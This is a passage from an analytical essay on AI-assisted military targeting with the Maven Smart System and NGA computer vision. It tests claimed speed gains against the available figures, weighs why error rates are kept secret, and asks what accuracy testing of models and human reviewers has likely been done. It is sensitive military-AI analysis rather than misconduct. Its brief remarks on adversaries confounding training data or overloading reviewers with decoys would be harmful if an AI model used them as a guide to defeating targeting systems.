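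Cukor's figures also limit that argument, because they show that a tenfold gain is compatible with what CSIS claims. In a job that once took an hour, people would have spent about 58 minutes gathering data and 108 seconds analysing it. If MSS made the whole job ten times faster, it would take six minutes, which would leave all 108 seconds for analysis and more than four minutes for gathering.

Even if gathering took no time, the job would still take 108 seconds, about 33 times faster than before. CSIS also repeats an anonymous NGA official's claim, from Manson's book, that language models made targeting five times faster on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would make targeting 50 times faster and cut the whole job to 72 seconds, less than people once spent on the analysis alone.

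At that speed, some of the gain would have to come from shorter analysis or from software doing part of it. This need not reduce quality, since software can count vehicles in a picture faster than a person and perhaps more accurately. But then the claim about rigour depends both on how well the software does the work and on people's freedom to check it.

The calculation is sensitive to Cukor's rough estimate. If people had spent 2 percent of their time on analysis instead of 3 percent, saving the other 98 percent would be just enough for a fiftyfold gain. The official's figures may also describe how many targets a command processed in a day, and that number could rise because more people worked on the targets.

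Better software could increase rigour. Probasco describes the older process as manual, inefficient and prone to errors at every step from collecting data to granting permission to fire. Software that carries coordinates from one step to the next removes the risk of someone mistyping them. The drop in errors in NGA's messages for ships makes this benefit plausible, although the NGA staff were not choosing targets.

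There is some evidence that users notice when a model gets worse. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had worked with developers to improve an algorithm after changing weather reduced its performance. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off after noticing a loss of accuracy. But Probasco does not say how far accuracy had fallen before anyone noticed, or how many bad detections the operators had already accepted.

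The CSIS claim is reasonable for collecting and moving data, but for judgement it is still a hypothesis, because CSIS cites no comparison of the mistakes people made with and without MSS. The word "can" makes the claim easier to defend, since a careful team with enough time could probably work faster without losing quality, but that would not show that a hurried team does so.

### The case for secrecy

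In August 2024, Whitworth told reporters that the number of detections per day was rising steeply and that Americans would be happy to hear it. He declined to give the figure, saying "I don't think we need to show those metrics", though he must have had some count or estimate to know that it was rising. Nine months later, he gave a very rough figure publicly, saying that NGA received millions of detections a day.

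Whitworth gave no reason for his refusal, but there is a good argument for keeping some figures secret. Later in the same conversation, while explaining why NGA needs experienced people to train its models, he warned that clever adversaries would confound some of the training data and model output. Publishing recall by vehicle, landscape and weather would help them. An enemy that knew a model found 90 percent of launchers on open ground but 20 percent under a particular net would buy more of those nets.

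Figures about reviewers could be sensitive too. If a command reported that its staff missed twice as many objects after midnight, an enemy might move its launchers then. An enemy could even use the total number of alerts to work out how many decoys would overload a headquarters.

The military already publishes figures that could help an enemy. If a US targeting cell can attack a target within minutes of sensing it, an enemy missile crew learns not to leave its truck parked for an hour. Officials may accept this risk because a reputation for speed can deter an attack. Publishing impressive speeds while withholding error rates still gives the public a one-sided picture, even if every published number is correct.

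The risk also depends on how much detail a figure contains. An enemy would learn little about where to hide if the military published a combined error rate for several exercises a year late, without naming objects or places. The military updates its models often, so the figure might by then describe software that no longer exists. But a combined rate would also be less useful to the public, because it could obscure poor results for rare objects.

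Inspectors with the right clearance can check the military's claims against error rates that would be dangerous to publish, and members of Congress can receive those rates in a closed hearing. The details would stay secret, but the public would have to trust the people who saw them.

### What the military has probably measured

The military has probably measured the accuracy of its models in much more detail than it has published. Probasco reports that the Maven programme hired the company MORSE to test models continuously during development. The programme also sometimes gave several suppliers the same task, including suppliers of computer-vision algorithms, to compare their approaches. A proper comparison would almost certainly have required scoring the results. Whitworth said in 2025 that at least three tests of models that combine images with text were showing gains in the speed and "completeness"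 of positive identification, but he gave no figures.

NGA also collects data that it could use to score detections. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, says computer vision runs on images first and helps analysts decide which ones to look at. Analysts then record what the images show, and NGA feeds these observations back into its AI systems.

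Comparing the analysts' records with the model's marks would give an estimate of precision, as long as the analysts were right. Recall would be harder to estimate because the records, like an audit of dismissed alerts, could leave out objects the model never marked. The more analysts rely on the model to decide where to look, the fewer of its misses they would record.

It is less clear whether anyone has measured the quality of human review. MSS can store damage assessments, and its records could show who accepted an alert and when, but somebody would still have to establish which decisions were correct. The experiment with West Point cadets scored every answer, but its results can't substitute for results from trained analysts using Maven.

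In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for software that could continuously evaluate AI models in a simulated working environment, according to ExecutiveGov. The unit wanted the software to support tests with a person involved and tests in which someone tries to make the model fail. The request doesn't prove that earlier tests left people out, since the unit may have wanted to replace tools it already had.

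Scarlet Dragon would have been one of the easiest places to measure reviewers' accuracy. Exercise organisers can know where the practice targets are, so they can count the targets that reviewers dismissed and the false alarms that reviewers accepted. Probasco lists testers and evaluators among the participants, but does not say whether they evaluated the soldiers' decisions or only the software.
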